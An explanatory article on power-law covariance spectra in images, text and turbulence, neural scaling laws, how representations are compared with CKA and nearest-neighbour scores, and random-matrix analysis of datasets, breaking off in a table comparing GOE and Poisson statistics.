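# Universal statistical structure in natural datasets and whether power-law scaling makes models' representations converge

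## Covariance spectra, neural scaling laws and how representations are compared

In large natural datasets, such as collections of photographs, variance falls off roughly as a power law across the independent directions of variation, ranked from most to least variable. Levi and Oz (2025), in *The Underlying Universal Statistical Structure of Natural Datasets*, argue that this structure is universal in the physics sense, meaning that very different systems can obey the same statistics once they are large enough.

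The error of neural networks trained on such data also falls as a power law as the networks grow. There is some evidence that separately trained networks come to learn similar relations among the same inputs, which researchers call representational convergence. Whether power laws in the data are enough to produce this convergence is an open question, and stating it precisely takes a little linear algebra.

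### The covariance matrix and its modes

As an example, we can use four photographs, A to D, with two pixels each. Subtracting each pixel's average brightness across the four photographs leaves its deviations from that average.

| Photograph | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −3 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

The covariance matrix records how each pair of features varies together. Each entry is the product of the two features' deviations, averaged over the photographs. For pixel 1 with itself, this is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, and pixel 2 with itself gives the same value. For pixel 1 with pixel 2, it is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. The rows of the matrix are therefore (5, 3) and (3, 5). In general, if the rows of X are M samples, the covariance matrix is Σ = XᵀX/M.

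An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretch. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. These two directions are the modes of the dataset. The pixels brighten together along the first mode, while one brightens as the other darkens along the second. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its mode, so the pixels' overall brightness accounts for 8 of the 10 units of variance and the contrast between them accounts for the other 2. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest, here 8 and 2, is the spectrum.

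The spectrum does not specify the directions of the modes. Rotating the four points by 45 degrees gives pixel 1 a variance of 8 and pixel 2 a variance of 2, and removes the correlation between them. The spectrum is still 8 and 2, but each mode is now a single pixel. The spectrum and the modes are separate properties of a dataset, and together they make up its second-order statistics, meaning everything that pairwise correlations capture. They omit any pattern that appears only among three or more features.

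Real datasets differ from this one mainly in size. In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, an earlier version of their paper, Levi and Oz (2023) used greyscale portraits of 109 by 89 pixels. Each portrait has 9,701 features, so the covariance matrix has about 94 million entries and 9,701 eigenvalues to rank.

### Power laws on logarithmic axes

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying its input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For a spectrum the input is the rank i, and the law reads

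λᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)

where λᵢ is the i-th largest eigenvalue. For FMNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing, Levi and Oz put α at about 1/4. Doubling the rank then multiplies the eigenvalue by 2^−1.25, or about 0.42, and it makes no difference whether one goes from the 20th to the 40th or from the 200th to the 400th.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log λᵢ = constant − (1+α) log i, so a power law is a straight line with slope −(1+α) on a plot with two logarithmic axes. An exponential decay, which loses a fixed fraction with each step in rank, curves downwards on the same plot. Noise with no correlation between features gives a nearly flat line, which corresponds to α = −1.

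Measured spectra follow a power law only in the long bulk between the first ten or so eigenvalues and an abrupt cut-off. A short stretch of almost any smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes, so the range over which a fit holds matters as much as how good it looks.

### What a neural scaling law is

A model's loss measures how bad its predictions are. For a language model, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave low probability to the word that came next. A neural scaling law is an observed pattern in which the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation.

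The classic statement for language models comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion (leaving out the parameters that encode the vocabulary) and found that, with plenty of data,

L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a fitted constant. The corresponding exponents were 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. These are small numbers. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters, supposing the line went on that far. Each law also holds only while nothing else is the bottleneck: an eightfold larger model needed about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

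A common refinement adds a floor, L = L∞ + A·C^−s, where C is whichever resource is growing. Only the excess above L∞ then forms a straight line on log-log axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this form but treats it as a local empirical model, because slopes differ between experimental regimes. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the field doesn't know why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent; structure in the data, the architecture and the training algorithm are all candidates.

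Some theories derive the power law in the loss curve from the power law in the data's covariance spectrum. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) takes a moderate version of this view, in which networks exploit power-law structure that images and text may already have, but warns that the exponents are not necessarily universal properties of the data.

A power law in a model's loss is poor evidence of a power law in its training data. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), small two-layer transformers (the architecture behind language models) learned to predict random walks on a random graph with 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges. Neither the walks nor the graph contains a power law. The loss still fell as a power law, which fitted the curves better than an exponential did. This is artificial data and a small model, but it is enough to show that the loss can follow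 a power law without one in the data.

Loss curves also can't show whether two networks with the same loss process their inputs in the same way. That requires examining the networks' internal representations. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in their networks by a factor of 40, with the number of parameters fixed, the loss changed by only a few per cent.

### Representations and centered kernel alignment

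A representation is the vector of internal activations that a model assigns to an input. Comparing two models' vectors number by number is no use, because the models might hold the same information in rotated coordinates or in vectors of different lengths. Researchers instead check whether the two models treat the same inputs as similar. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* likens these shared relations to a melody that survives a change of key.

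Suppose X holds one model's activations for n inputs, one input per row, and Y holds the other model's activations for the same inputs, both with the averages removed. Then XXᵀ is an n-by-n table, the kernel matrix, whose entries measure how similar the model makes each pair of inputs. (Some papers call this table the Gram matrix and others use that name for the covariance matrix. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues, apart from a factor of n.) Linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables:

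CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As *SOTAlign* (2026) explains, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two centred kernel matrices when each is written as one long vector. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation does not change it.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA, a score for comparing networks' representations that ignores only rotation and rescaling. They justify this limit by proving that a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation, including those that stretch some directions and squash others, can't distinguish between representations once each has as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. They also tested CKA on ten networks with the same architecture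 but different random starting weights. Given a layer in one network, CKA identified the corresponding layer in another 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 10.6% for canonical correlation analysis, an older method.

The table can also be read as the vectors that one model assigns to photographs A to D. Suppose a second model uses the same four vectors but swaps those of B and C. The two models have the same covariance matrix, and so the same spectrum and modes, but the CKA between them is 512/1088, or about 0.47. If B and D are swapped instead, it is 64/1088, or about 0.06. Two representations can therefore have identical second-order statistics and still disagree almost completely about which inputs are alike. Real training doesn't shuffle a model's outputs and does tie vectors to inputs, but the representation's spectrum doesn't determine which vector goes with which input.

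Kornblith and colleagues also rewrite the formula in terms of eigenvalues:

CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of XXᵀ, and μⱼ and vⱼ are those of YYᵀ. Each uᵢ contains the n inputs' relative scores along one mode of the first model, so uᵢ · vⱼ measures how closely these scores match those along a mode of the second. The similarity measure weights each match by the product of the two modes' eigenvalues, λᵢμⱼ, so it depends most heavily on the modes with the largest eigenvalues.

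How heavily CKA favors the largest modes depends on the spectrum. Suppose a representation has 1,000 modes with α = 1/4 and the power law holds from the first mode. The top ten modes then carry about 61% of the variance, but they supply over 98% of the CKA score when the representation is compared with itself. Two models could differ in the other 990 modes and still score very high. Kornblith and colleagues saw something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Two networks with different starting weights shared mainly their largest modes, and in the penultimate layer the shared part had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

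### The mutual nearest-neighbour score

CKA takes account of every pair of inputs, however unrelated. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, doubted that it matters exactly how similar two models make an orange and Bill Gates. When they tried CKA they found only a weak trend towards agreement, and they switched to a local measure. For each input, list its k nearest neighbours in each representation, and take the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. The score is the average over all n inputs:

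m = (1/n) Σᵢ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k

where Sᵢ and Tᵢ are the two sets of neighbours of input i. Here is an example with five inputs, k = 2, and representations that consist of a single number each.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Nearest two, model 1 | Nearest two, model 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | B, C | C, B | 2 of 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | A, C | E, C | 1 of 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | B, A | A, B | 2 of 2 |
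| D | 7 | 10 | C, E | E, B | 1 of 2 |
| E | 12 | 6 | D, C | B, D | 1 of 2 |

The score is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7. Input A scores 1 even though the two models rank its neighbours differently, because only membership of the list counts.

A score of 0.7 is less impressive than it looks, because two models that picked neighbours at random would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here. Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by feeding images to the former and the matching captions to the latter, using 1,024 pairs and k = 10. By the same formula, chance is about 0.01. Their best score was 0.16, about sixteen times chance, but the two models still disagreed on 84% of the neighbours. They also compared many pairs of layers and kept the best, which raises the score somewhat. They leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment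 with major differences still to explain. Critics have since found further flaws in both kinds of score.

### Three meanings of "universal"

Much of the argument over universal structure in data runs together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that datasets share the form of the spectrum. Each spectrum is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the slopes can differ. A stronger claim is that they share the exponent α, so the lines are parallel. The remaining claim is that they share the modes, which are the directions of variation. Neither of these last two claims implies the other. Rotating the two-pixel photographs changed both modes but kept the spectrum of 8 and 2, while a covariance matrix with rows (5, 1) and (1, 5) has the same modes as the original photographs but eigenvalues of 6 and 4.

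Levi and Oz report that every image dataset they tested had a spectrum of the same form, with a power-law bulk and α positive and no larger than 1/2, but they fit α to each dataset separately. To imitate real data, they generate random numbers using a diagonal covariance matrix with chosen eigenvalues, so each mode of the underlying distribution is one coordinate axis. This is a sensible simplification for studying a spectrum, but it can't show that two real datasets vary in the same directions.

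A photograph and a sentence have no features in common, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for images and text to share modes. They can be compared only through matched examples, such as captioned pictures, by checking whether a mode in one orders the examples in the same way as a mode in the other. The eigenvalue form of CKA measures this for two representations, and agreement between models depends on it far more directly than on the slope of a power law.

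There are three possible explanations for why models' representations might become more alike as the models grow. The first is that training on data with a power-law spectrum is enough by itself, because the spectrum determines what a model can learn at each size, and models that learn the same things end up alike. The second, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, is that representations converge because the data have shared causes. On this view, images and text record the same world, and larger models recover more of its statistics. The third is that the similarity comes from architecture and training, since people build most models with similar designs and methods, for similar hardware.

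## Power laws in images, text and physical data

The power law in images was known long before modern neural networks. *The statistics of natural images* (Ruderman, 1994) traces it to a 1957 study of television signals, with rediscoveries in 1978 and 1987. Ruderman's own data were photographs of New Jersey woods in spring.

Any greyscale image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with a direction and a spatial frequency k, which counts cycles per degree of the visual field. The power at a frequency is the average squared strength of the waves there. In the woods it followed

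S(k) ∝ 1/k^(2−η), with η = 0.19

over a nearly 300-fold range of frequencies, so doubling the frequency left about 29% of the power. Photographs of beaches gave η of about −0.3. The usual summary, that power falls as the inverse square of frequency, is therefore an approximation, and the error depends on the scenery.

If the inverse-square law were exact, every octave of frequencies would contribute the same variance and no scale would stand out, because each octave has four times as many waves as the one below it, each with a quarter of the power. Ruderman and Bialek point out in *Statistics of Natural Images* that this is a property of the whole collection, so a single photograph need not look the same at every magnification.

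### From wave power to eigenvalues

Ruderman measured the power of waves, whereas a spectrum here means the ranked eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. The two are connected if the covariance of two pixels depends only on their separation, because the modes are then waves. Four pixels in a ring illustrate this. Each pixel has variance 4, covariance 2 with each neighbour and covariance 1 with the pixel opposite, so the rows of the matrix are (4, 2, 1, 2), (2, 4, 2, 1), (1, 2, 4, 2) and (2, 1, 2, 4).

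Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 9 times the same vector. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives 3 times that vector, and (1, −1, 1, −1) comes back unchanged, with eigenvalue 1. These are waves with zero, one and two cycles around the ring. The remaining mode, (0, 1, 0, −1), is the one-cycle wave shifted by a pixel, and its eigenvalue is also 3. On a ring of any size, the eigenvalue of a wave that advances by an angle k per pixel is

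λ(k) = Σ C(d) cos(kd)

where C(d) is the covariance at separation d and the sum runs over all separations. This is the variance along the wave, which is its power. A photograph doesn't wrap around like a ring, so its modes are only approximately waves, but the approximation improves as the image grows.

The next step is to rank the waves. Plot each one as a point, with its horizontal frequency on one axis and its vertical frequency on the other. The waves that fit in the image form a regular grid, and those with frequency below k fill a disc of area πk². Because power falls with frequency, these are also the waves with the largest eigenvalues. A wave at frequency k therefore has a rank i proportional to k², and substituting k ∝ √i gives

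λᵢ ∝ k^−(2−η) ∝ i^−(1−η/2)

If power falls exactly as the inverse square of frequency, the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i, so α = 0. In general α = −η/2, or about −0.10 for the woods and 0.15 for the beaches. Ruderman averaged over directions, although the woods had extra power along the horizontal and the vertical. This unevenness changes the disc's shape, but its area still grows as k² as long as power falls at the same rate in every direction.

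The assumption that an image's statistics don't depend on position is stronger. Ruderman made it true of his photographs by pointing the camera in random directions. It is false for portraits with centred faces and for centred handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are nearly always blank while the central ones vary a lot. The modes of such a dataset needn't be waves, and the derivation doesn't predict its spectrum. Yet Levi and Oz fitted a power law with α near 1/4 to FMNIST, whose pictures of clothing are also centred. Position-independence therefore can't be the whole explanation for power laws in image datasets.

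The power spectrum also leaves out most of what makes a photograph recognisable. It measures the strength of each wave but not how the waves line up to form edges. Ruderman notes that images drawn from a Gaussian distribution, in which the alignment is random, look nothing like natural scenes. Real photographs are far from Gaussian. When he averaged blocks of about a thousand pixels, the distribution of contrast kept its long tails, whereas averaging that many independent pixels would have made it nearly Gaussian.

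### Zipf's law and the covariance of text

Text has no built-in numerical features like an image's pixel values, so researchers have to choose them. The simplest choice is one-hot encoding, which represents each word in the vocabulary as a vector with a 1 in that word's own coordinate and 0 everywhere else.

If X holds one such vector per row, the matrix XᵀX/n is easy to work out. No vector has a 1 in two places, so every entry off the diagonal is zero. The diagonal entry for a word is the fraction of rows in which it occurs, which is its frequency. The eigenvalues are therefore the word frequencies, a fact that Kunstner and Bach (2025) use in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. (They skip the subtraction of averages. Putting it back lowers each eigenvalue, but never below the next frequency in the ranking, so a power law survives.)

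The linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, a pattern now called Zipf's law. With one-hot encoding, this already gives a power-law spectrum with α = 0. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) reports Zipf exponents of 0.935 for WikiText-2 (about two million words) and 0.944 for OpenWebText (about two billion). Both correspond to α of about −0.06.

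When the exponent is above 1, the top modes keep a fixed share of the total however large the vocabulary becomes, while at 1 or below their share shrinks towards zero. With 50,257 modes, the vocabulary size for OpenWebText, the first hundred carry about 38% of the total when the exponent is 0.944 and about 77% when it is 1.25. Kunstner and Bach worked out how the exponent affects the training of a simple linear model that predicts the next word from the current one. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. When the exponent is above 1, the number of steps needed to reach a given relative error doesn't depend on vocabulary size, but at exactly 1, the number needed for an accurate solution grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size.

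A single exponent may be too simple for real text. *Zipf's law in China's local government work reports* cites evidence that common and rare words often follow power laws with different slopes. The one-hot spectrum also contains no information about meaning. Each mode is essentially a single word, and "cat" is as far from "dog" as it is from "thermodynamics". The relations between words depend on which words occur together, and word frequencies don't determine that.

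### Turbulence and chaos

Levi and Oz (2023) extended the comparison to fluids in *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence*. They analysed 435-by-435-pixel images of vorticity, the local rate of spin, from two-dimensional flows that Oz's collaborator Tim Whittaker had simulated. The chaotic images came from the period before the flow developed the statistical scaling of turbulence. They computed covariance spectra from 2,000 images per dataset.

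The eigenvalues for the turbulent images followed a single power law with α of about −2/3, so they fell only as i^−1/3. The spectrum for the chaotic images had several stretches with different slopes, and the spectrum for uncorrelated noise was nearly flat.

Levi and Oz found the turbulent value curious. In turbulence, the squared difference in velocity between two points grows as the distance between them to the power ξ, where ξ is about 2/3, and α came out close to −ξ. The Fourier derivation offers an explanation, because the force driving these simulations has the same statistics everywhere. In two dimensions, that growth in velocity differences implies that the power of velocity waves falls as k^−(2+ξ). Vorticity is a derivative of velocity, which multiplies the power by k² and leaves k^−ξ. Since rank grows as k², the eigenvalues fall as i^−ξ/2, and

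α = ξ/2 − 1

For ξ = 2/3, the expression ξ/2 − 1 gives −2/3, as observed. But it equals −ξ only at that value, so the match is probably an arithmetical coincidence. The measurement also warrants some caution, because an image of this size has 189,225 pixels and 2,000 images can yield at most 2,000 non-zero eigenvalues, about 1% of the total. Sampling noise can distort even those when the true spectrum is this flat.

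### Comparing the exponents

The next table puts the measurements in the same convention. For Ruderman's photographs, the derivation above supplies the conversion.

| Data | Source | α | Effect of doubling the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of woods | Ruderman | −0.10 | eigenvalue × 0.53 |
| Photographs of beaches | Ruderman | 0.15 | × 0.45 |
| Natural-image datasets | Levi and Oz | 0 to 0.5 | × 0.50 to 0.35 |
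| Words, one-hot | Enoch and Dohmatob | −0.06 | × 0.52 |
| Turbulent vorticity | Levi and Oz | −0.67 | × 0.79 |
| Chaotic vorticity | Levi and Oz | several | varies |
| Uncorrelated noise | Levi and Oz | −1 | × 1 |

Most of these datasets share only the form of the spectrum, which is the weakest kind of universality, and the chaotic flows don't fit a single power law. The exponents clearly differ. Photographs and words cluster around α = 0, which is worth explaining, but the value for words depends on the choice of one-hot encoding and on how the text is split into words. There is also no evidence here of shared modes. The modes of randomly aimed photographs are approximately waves and those of one-hot text are approximately single words, so two datasets with identical exponents could still vary in unrelated ways.

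### Why natural data might follow power laws

The most likely explanation for power laws in images is based on the objects in them. Ruderman suggested that photographs lack a preferred scale because objects can be at any distance from the camera, and in a 1997 paper he related the power spectrum to a power law in the sizes of independent regions. Lee, Mumford and Huang developed this idea in *Occlusion Models for Natural Images* (2001). They built artificial images from opaque discs placed at random, with nearer discs hiding those behind, and worked out which distribution of disc sizes makes the images' statistics independent of scale.

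The answer follows from shrinking the picture to half its width and height. Each unit of area then holds four times as many discs, and the discs with radii in a narrow band around r are those that had radii in a band twice as wide around 2r. If f(r) is the density of discs of radius r in the original picture, the density at r in the shrunken picture is 4 × 2 × f(2r). For the statistics to stay the same, f(r) must equal 8f(2r), so f(r) falls as 1/r³.

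The power law for disc sizes can't hold at every size. Without a smallest disc, microscopic discs would cover the image, and without a largest one, a single disc would usually fill it. With radii from 1/8 to 2,048 units, Lee and colleagues found that covariance falls with distance roughly as x^−0.14, apart from a constant. This gives η of about 0.14, fairly close to the 0.19 that Ruderman measured in the woods. The model also explains the sharp edges and patches of uniform brightness that a Gaussian image with similar scaling lacks. However, it explains the power law in images by assuming another in the sizes of objects.

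Explanations of Zipf's law often start from hidden variables, which are unobserved causes that influence what appears in the data. Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta (2013) argued in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* that such variables produce the law without any precise tuning of parameters. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016), in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables*, gave a simpler version that covers words. They define the energy of a word as E = −log(frequency), so rare words have high energy, and show that its rank r satisfies

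log r(E) = E + log P(E)

Here P(E) is a smoothed version of the probability that a word drawn from the text has energy E. If P is constant, rank is exactly inversely proportional to frequency, which is Zipf's law. If P varies tenfold while frequencies vary a millionfold, the law is still a decent approximation. The energies therefore have to cover a wide range, though not necessarily evenly.

A single simple source usually gives a narrow range of frequencies, and mixing sources with different typical frequencies widens it. In Aitchison and colleagues' account of words, the hidden variable is the part of speech. Conjunctions are few and common, while nouns are many and mostly rare. Zipf's law holds for all the classes combined, but not for either of these alone. Verbs may follow it by themselves, since they range from "is" to very specialised actions. Part of speech accounts for 58% of the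 variance in energy, which is a lot for a single variable. Lestrade (2017) makes a related proposal in *Unzipping Zipf's law*. The paper's computer simulation produces the law only when word classes differ in size and words differ in how specific their meanings are.

These explanations account for frequencies. They also apply to a covariance spectrum when one-hot encoding turns frequencies into eigenvalues, but they don't explain the spectrum of pixel data.

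Hierarchy is a more general candidate. Suppose that the variation in a dataset forms a tree. Animals divide into mammals and birds, mammals into dogs and cats, and so on, with b branches at each split. Level l then has b^l distinctions. Suppose also that the total variance at each level is ρ times the total at the level above. A single distinction at level l has variance proportional to (ρ/b)^l and a rank of around b^l. Eliminating l gives a power law with

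α = −log ρ / log b

If every level carries the same total variance, ρ is 1 and the eigenvalues fall as 1/i. With two branches per split and α = 1/4, each level has 84% of the variance of the one above, and the first four levels of an infinite tree contain half the total variance. Matching the turbulent exponent would require ρ of about 1.6, so finer levels would carry more variance than coarser ones.

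A power law arises easily in this argument because it requires only that the number of distinctions grow steadily and the importance of each fall steadily. But its exponent depends on ρ and b, and the argument gives no reason for these to be the same for photographs, prose and fluids.

### A power law with almost nothing to learn

A power-law spectrum doesn't guarantee that a dataset has much for a large model to learn. For example, suppose someone picks a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flips it twenty times, records the sequence as one word, and starts again with a new coin. Any particular sequence with h heads has probability 1/(21 × C(20, h)), where C(20, h) is the number of sequences with that many heads.

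| Heads | Frequency of each sequence | Last rank with this frequency | Rank × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 20 | 0.048 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 1 or 19 | 0.0024 | 42 | 0.10 |
| 2 or 18 | 0.00025 | 422 | 0.11 |
| 5 or 15 | 0.0000031 | 43,400 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.00000026 | 1,048,576 | 0.27 |

Frequency falls by a factor of about 185,000 from the top of the table to the bottom, while rank times frequency changes by less than a factor of three. Ties make the full curve a series of steps, but its overall slope on logarithmic axes is about −0.92, close to the −0.94 for real text. The hidden-variable mechanism produces this pattern, with the coin's bias as the hidden variable. One-hot encoding would turn these frequencies into a roughly power-law spectrum over a million modes.

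There is very little to learn from the flips, however. A thousand flips would provide only about 4.4 bits of information about the coin's bias, and a million about 9.4. After m flips with h heads, the best estimate of the probability that the next is heads is (h + 1)/(m + 2). A model that had found this formula could not improve by being larger, while one that memorised the frequency of each sequence separately could keep improving until it had stored a million of them.

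For ever larger models to keep improving on a dataset, the predictive information itself has to be scale-free. Each finer level of the tree must contain new regularities that help with prediction, and their total predictive value must stay roughly constant from one level to the next. If that value drops quickly at finer levels, a small model soon learns nearly everything, whereas if it grows quickly, most of the structure is in details too fine for any practical model to learn, and the data look like noise. Varied text plausibly satisfies the condition, because what a model learns from tax law is of little help with football reports, and both have rare details as well as common patterns. This argument rests on examples, and measuring how predictive information divides among scales is much harder than ranking eigenvalues.

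*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a random-walk experiment in which the loss followed a power law although neither the walks nor the graph contained one. This result counts against the claim that a power-law spectrum is necessary, though not sufficient, for a neural scaling law.

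## Random-matrix analysis of natural datasets

In the 1950s the physicist Eugene Wigner was studying heavy atomic nuclei, whose internal interactions are too complicated to calculate. He proposed replacing the unknown matrix of interactions with a matrix of random numbers, and the gaps between its eigenvalues resembled the gaps between the nuclei's energy levels. Random matrix theory is the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices. Levi and Oz apply it to datasets. If the covariance matrix of a collection of photographs has the same eigenvalue statistics as a simple random matrix, theorists can use the random matrix in its place when they analyse how networks learn.

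### Five image datasets

Levi and Oz examined MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet (small photographs of many kinds of objects) and the CelebA portraits. Each dataset's spectrum had about ten large eigenvalues, a power-law bulk with α of at most 1/2, and a tail of very small eigenvalues.

Levi and Oz kept the main findings but changed some of the emphasis in the 2025 version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They dropped "scaling laws" from the title. In the preprint's abstract, they claimed that Gaussian data could "completely" model the power law, whereas in the ICML abstract they call it "reproducible" with such data.

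As Levi and Oz added more random noise to FMNIST, the fitted α fell continuously from about 1/4 to −1, the value for uncorrelated noise. They take this as confirmation that α measures the strength of correlations between pixels.

Independent noise of variance σ² in every pixel adds σ² to every eigenvalue, which hardly affects the large ones but is much larger than the small ones. The next table shows the effect on an exact power law with α = 1/4 when σ² equals the hundredth eigenvalue, here set to 1. The last column gives the α that matches the slope at each rank.

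| Rank | Eigenvalue without noise | With noise | Local α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | −0.38 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 1.13 | −0.85 |

The noisy spectrum flattens towards the tail. A straight line fitted to it has an intermediate slope, but the noisy data don't follow a power law with that exponent. The experiment shows that noise hides the correlations, as it would in a dataset with any other spectrum.

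### Gaussian data with a Toeplitz spectrum

To imitate the bulk, Levi and Oz start from a Toeplitz matrix, which has the same entry all the way along each diagonal. The entry for features i and j then depends only on how far apart they are in a list:

Tᵢⱼ = Iᵢⱼ + c|i − j|^α

Here I is the identity matrix and c sets the strength of the second term. The entries shrink with distance if α is negative and grow if it is positive. For a large number of features d, Levi and Oz derive a spectrum proportional to (d/i)^(1+α), so α determines the exponent of the power law.

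With positive α, however, T can't be a covariance matrix. For example, with three features, α = 1 and c = 1, T has the rows (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Multiplying T by (1, 0, −1) gives (−1, 0, 1), so one eigenvalue is −1, which would mean a negative variance in that direction. Levi and Oz therefore generate data with a diagonal covariance matrix whose diagonal entries are the singular values of T. Because T is symmetric, these are the absolute values of its eigenvalues.

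However, they infer from the positive α of real images that correlations between features grow with distance, which is doubtful. Changing a matrix's sign doesn't change its singular values, so a covariance equal to a constant minus c|i − j|^α would produce nearly the same bulk. That covariance falls with distance, as it does in photographs.

The model does show that a Gaussian distribution can reproduce the bulk of a natural spectrum. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) instead concludes that the gap between real images and uncorrelated Gaussian data indicates a need for statistics beyond means and covariances. Classifying images may well require such statistics, but this gap is not evidence that it does, because the covariance matrix contains only second-order statistics and correlated Gaussian data are enough to close the gap.

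### How sampling spreads the eigenvalues

Researchers cannot directly observe the population covariance, which is the covariance matrix of the distribution behind a dataset. They instead compute a sample covariance from M examples, and its eigenvalues differ from the population's even when M is large. For Gaussian data, statisticians call the sample covariance a Wishart matrix.

The simplest case is uncorrelated noise with variance 1 in every feature, where every population eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues spread out around 1 according to the Marchenko–Pastur law,

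ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγλ), with λ± = (1 ± √γ)²

where ρ is the density of eigenvalues at λ and γ = d/M is the number of features per sample. An FMNIST picture has 784 pixels. Noise of that size with 50,000 samples has eigenvalues from about 0.77 to 1.27. With 1,000 samples they run from 0.013 to 3.6, a factor of about 270, although no direction in the population is more variable than any other.

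Silverstein and Bai extended this law to other population spectra in 1995. If the population eigenvalues are t₁ to t_d, one first solves

m(z) = 1 / (−z + (1/M) Σₖ tₖ/(1 + tₖ m(z)))

for the complex number m, with z equal to λ plus a tiny imaginary part. The density at λ is then the imaginary part of m divided by πγ. The unknown m appears on both sides because the sampling errors in different modes affect one another. When every tₖ is 1, the equation is quadratic and its solution is the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a power law it generally has to be solved by computer, although Levi and Oz reduce it to a compact algebraic equation on their ICML poster.

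They compared densities as well as slopes, and the densities do distinguish natural images from noise. Their generated data closely matched the bulk densities of FMNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the Marchenko–Pastur law matched only the uncorrelated noise.

### The spacing of eigenvalues

The rest of the random-matrix analysis concerns the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. A matrix with two rows shows why they have a characteristic pattern. If the rows are (a, b) and (b, c), the gap between the eigenvalues is

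√((a − c)² + 4b²)

For the two-pixel photographs, with a = c = 5 and b = 3, this gives 6, the difference between 8 and 2. The gap is zero only if a = c and b = 0. If the entries are random, a and c are rarely almost equal while b is also close to zero, so tiny gaps are rare. Physicists call this effect level repulsion. If b is always zero, a tiny gap only requires a and c to be almost equal, so tiny gaps are common.

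The standard reference for repulsion is the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE), which consists of symmetric matrices with Gaussian random entries. For no repulsion, it is a set of eigenvalues scattered independently along a line, which has Poisson statistics. In quantum physics, GOE gaps are typical of chaotic systems and Poisson gaps of integrable ones, whose motion is regular, so Levi and Oz call datasets "chaotic", using the word only to describe the gaps.

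Eigenvalues lie closer together in some parts of a spectrum than in others, so the gaps between them must be put on a common scale to be compared. Levi and Oz fit a smooth curve (a degree-12 polynomial) to the count of eigenvalues below each value, then replace each eigenvalue with the curve's height at that point. This makes the average gap 1 throughout the spectrum. The procedure is called unfolding, and its result depends somewhat on the choice of curve.

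The r-statistic is the average ratio of the smaller gap to the larger across all pairs of neighbouring eigenvalue gaps. For example, eigenvalues of 1, 3, 4 and 8 have gaps of 2, 1 and 4, which give ratios of 1/2 and 1/4 and an average of 0.375. The statistic doesn't require unfolding, because neighbouring gaps come from the same part of the spectrum and the local scale cancels in their ratio.

Both of these measures concern close neighbours. The spectral form factor measures order over longer distances. For n unfolded eigenvalues eₖ, it is

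K(τ) = |Σₖ exp(−2πi eₖτ)|² / n

Each eigenvalue contributes an arrow of length 1, whose direction makes one full turn for every 1/τ average gaps along the spectrum, or every ten gaps at τ = 0.1. If the eigenvalues are evenly spread over such distances, the arrows nearly cancel and K is small. Arrows from independently scattered eigenvalues cancel less completely, and K is about 1. The next table gives the predictions.

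| Measure | GOE | Poisson |
|---|---|---|
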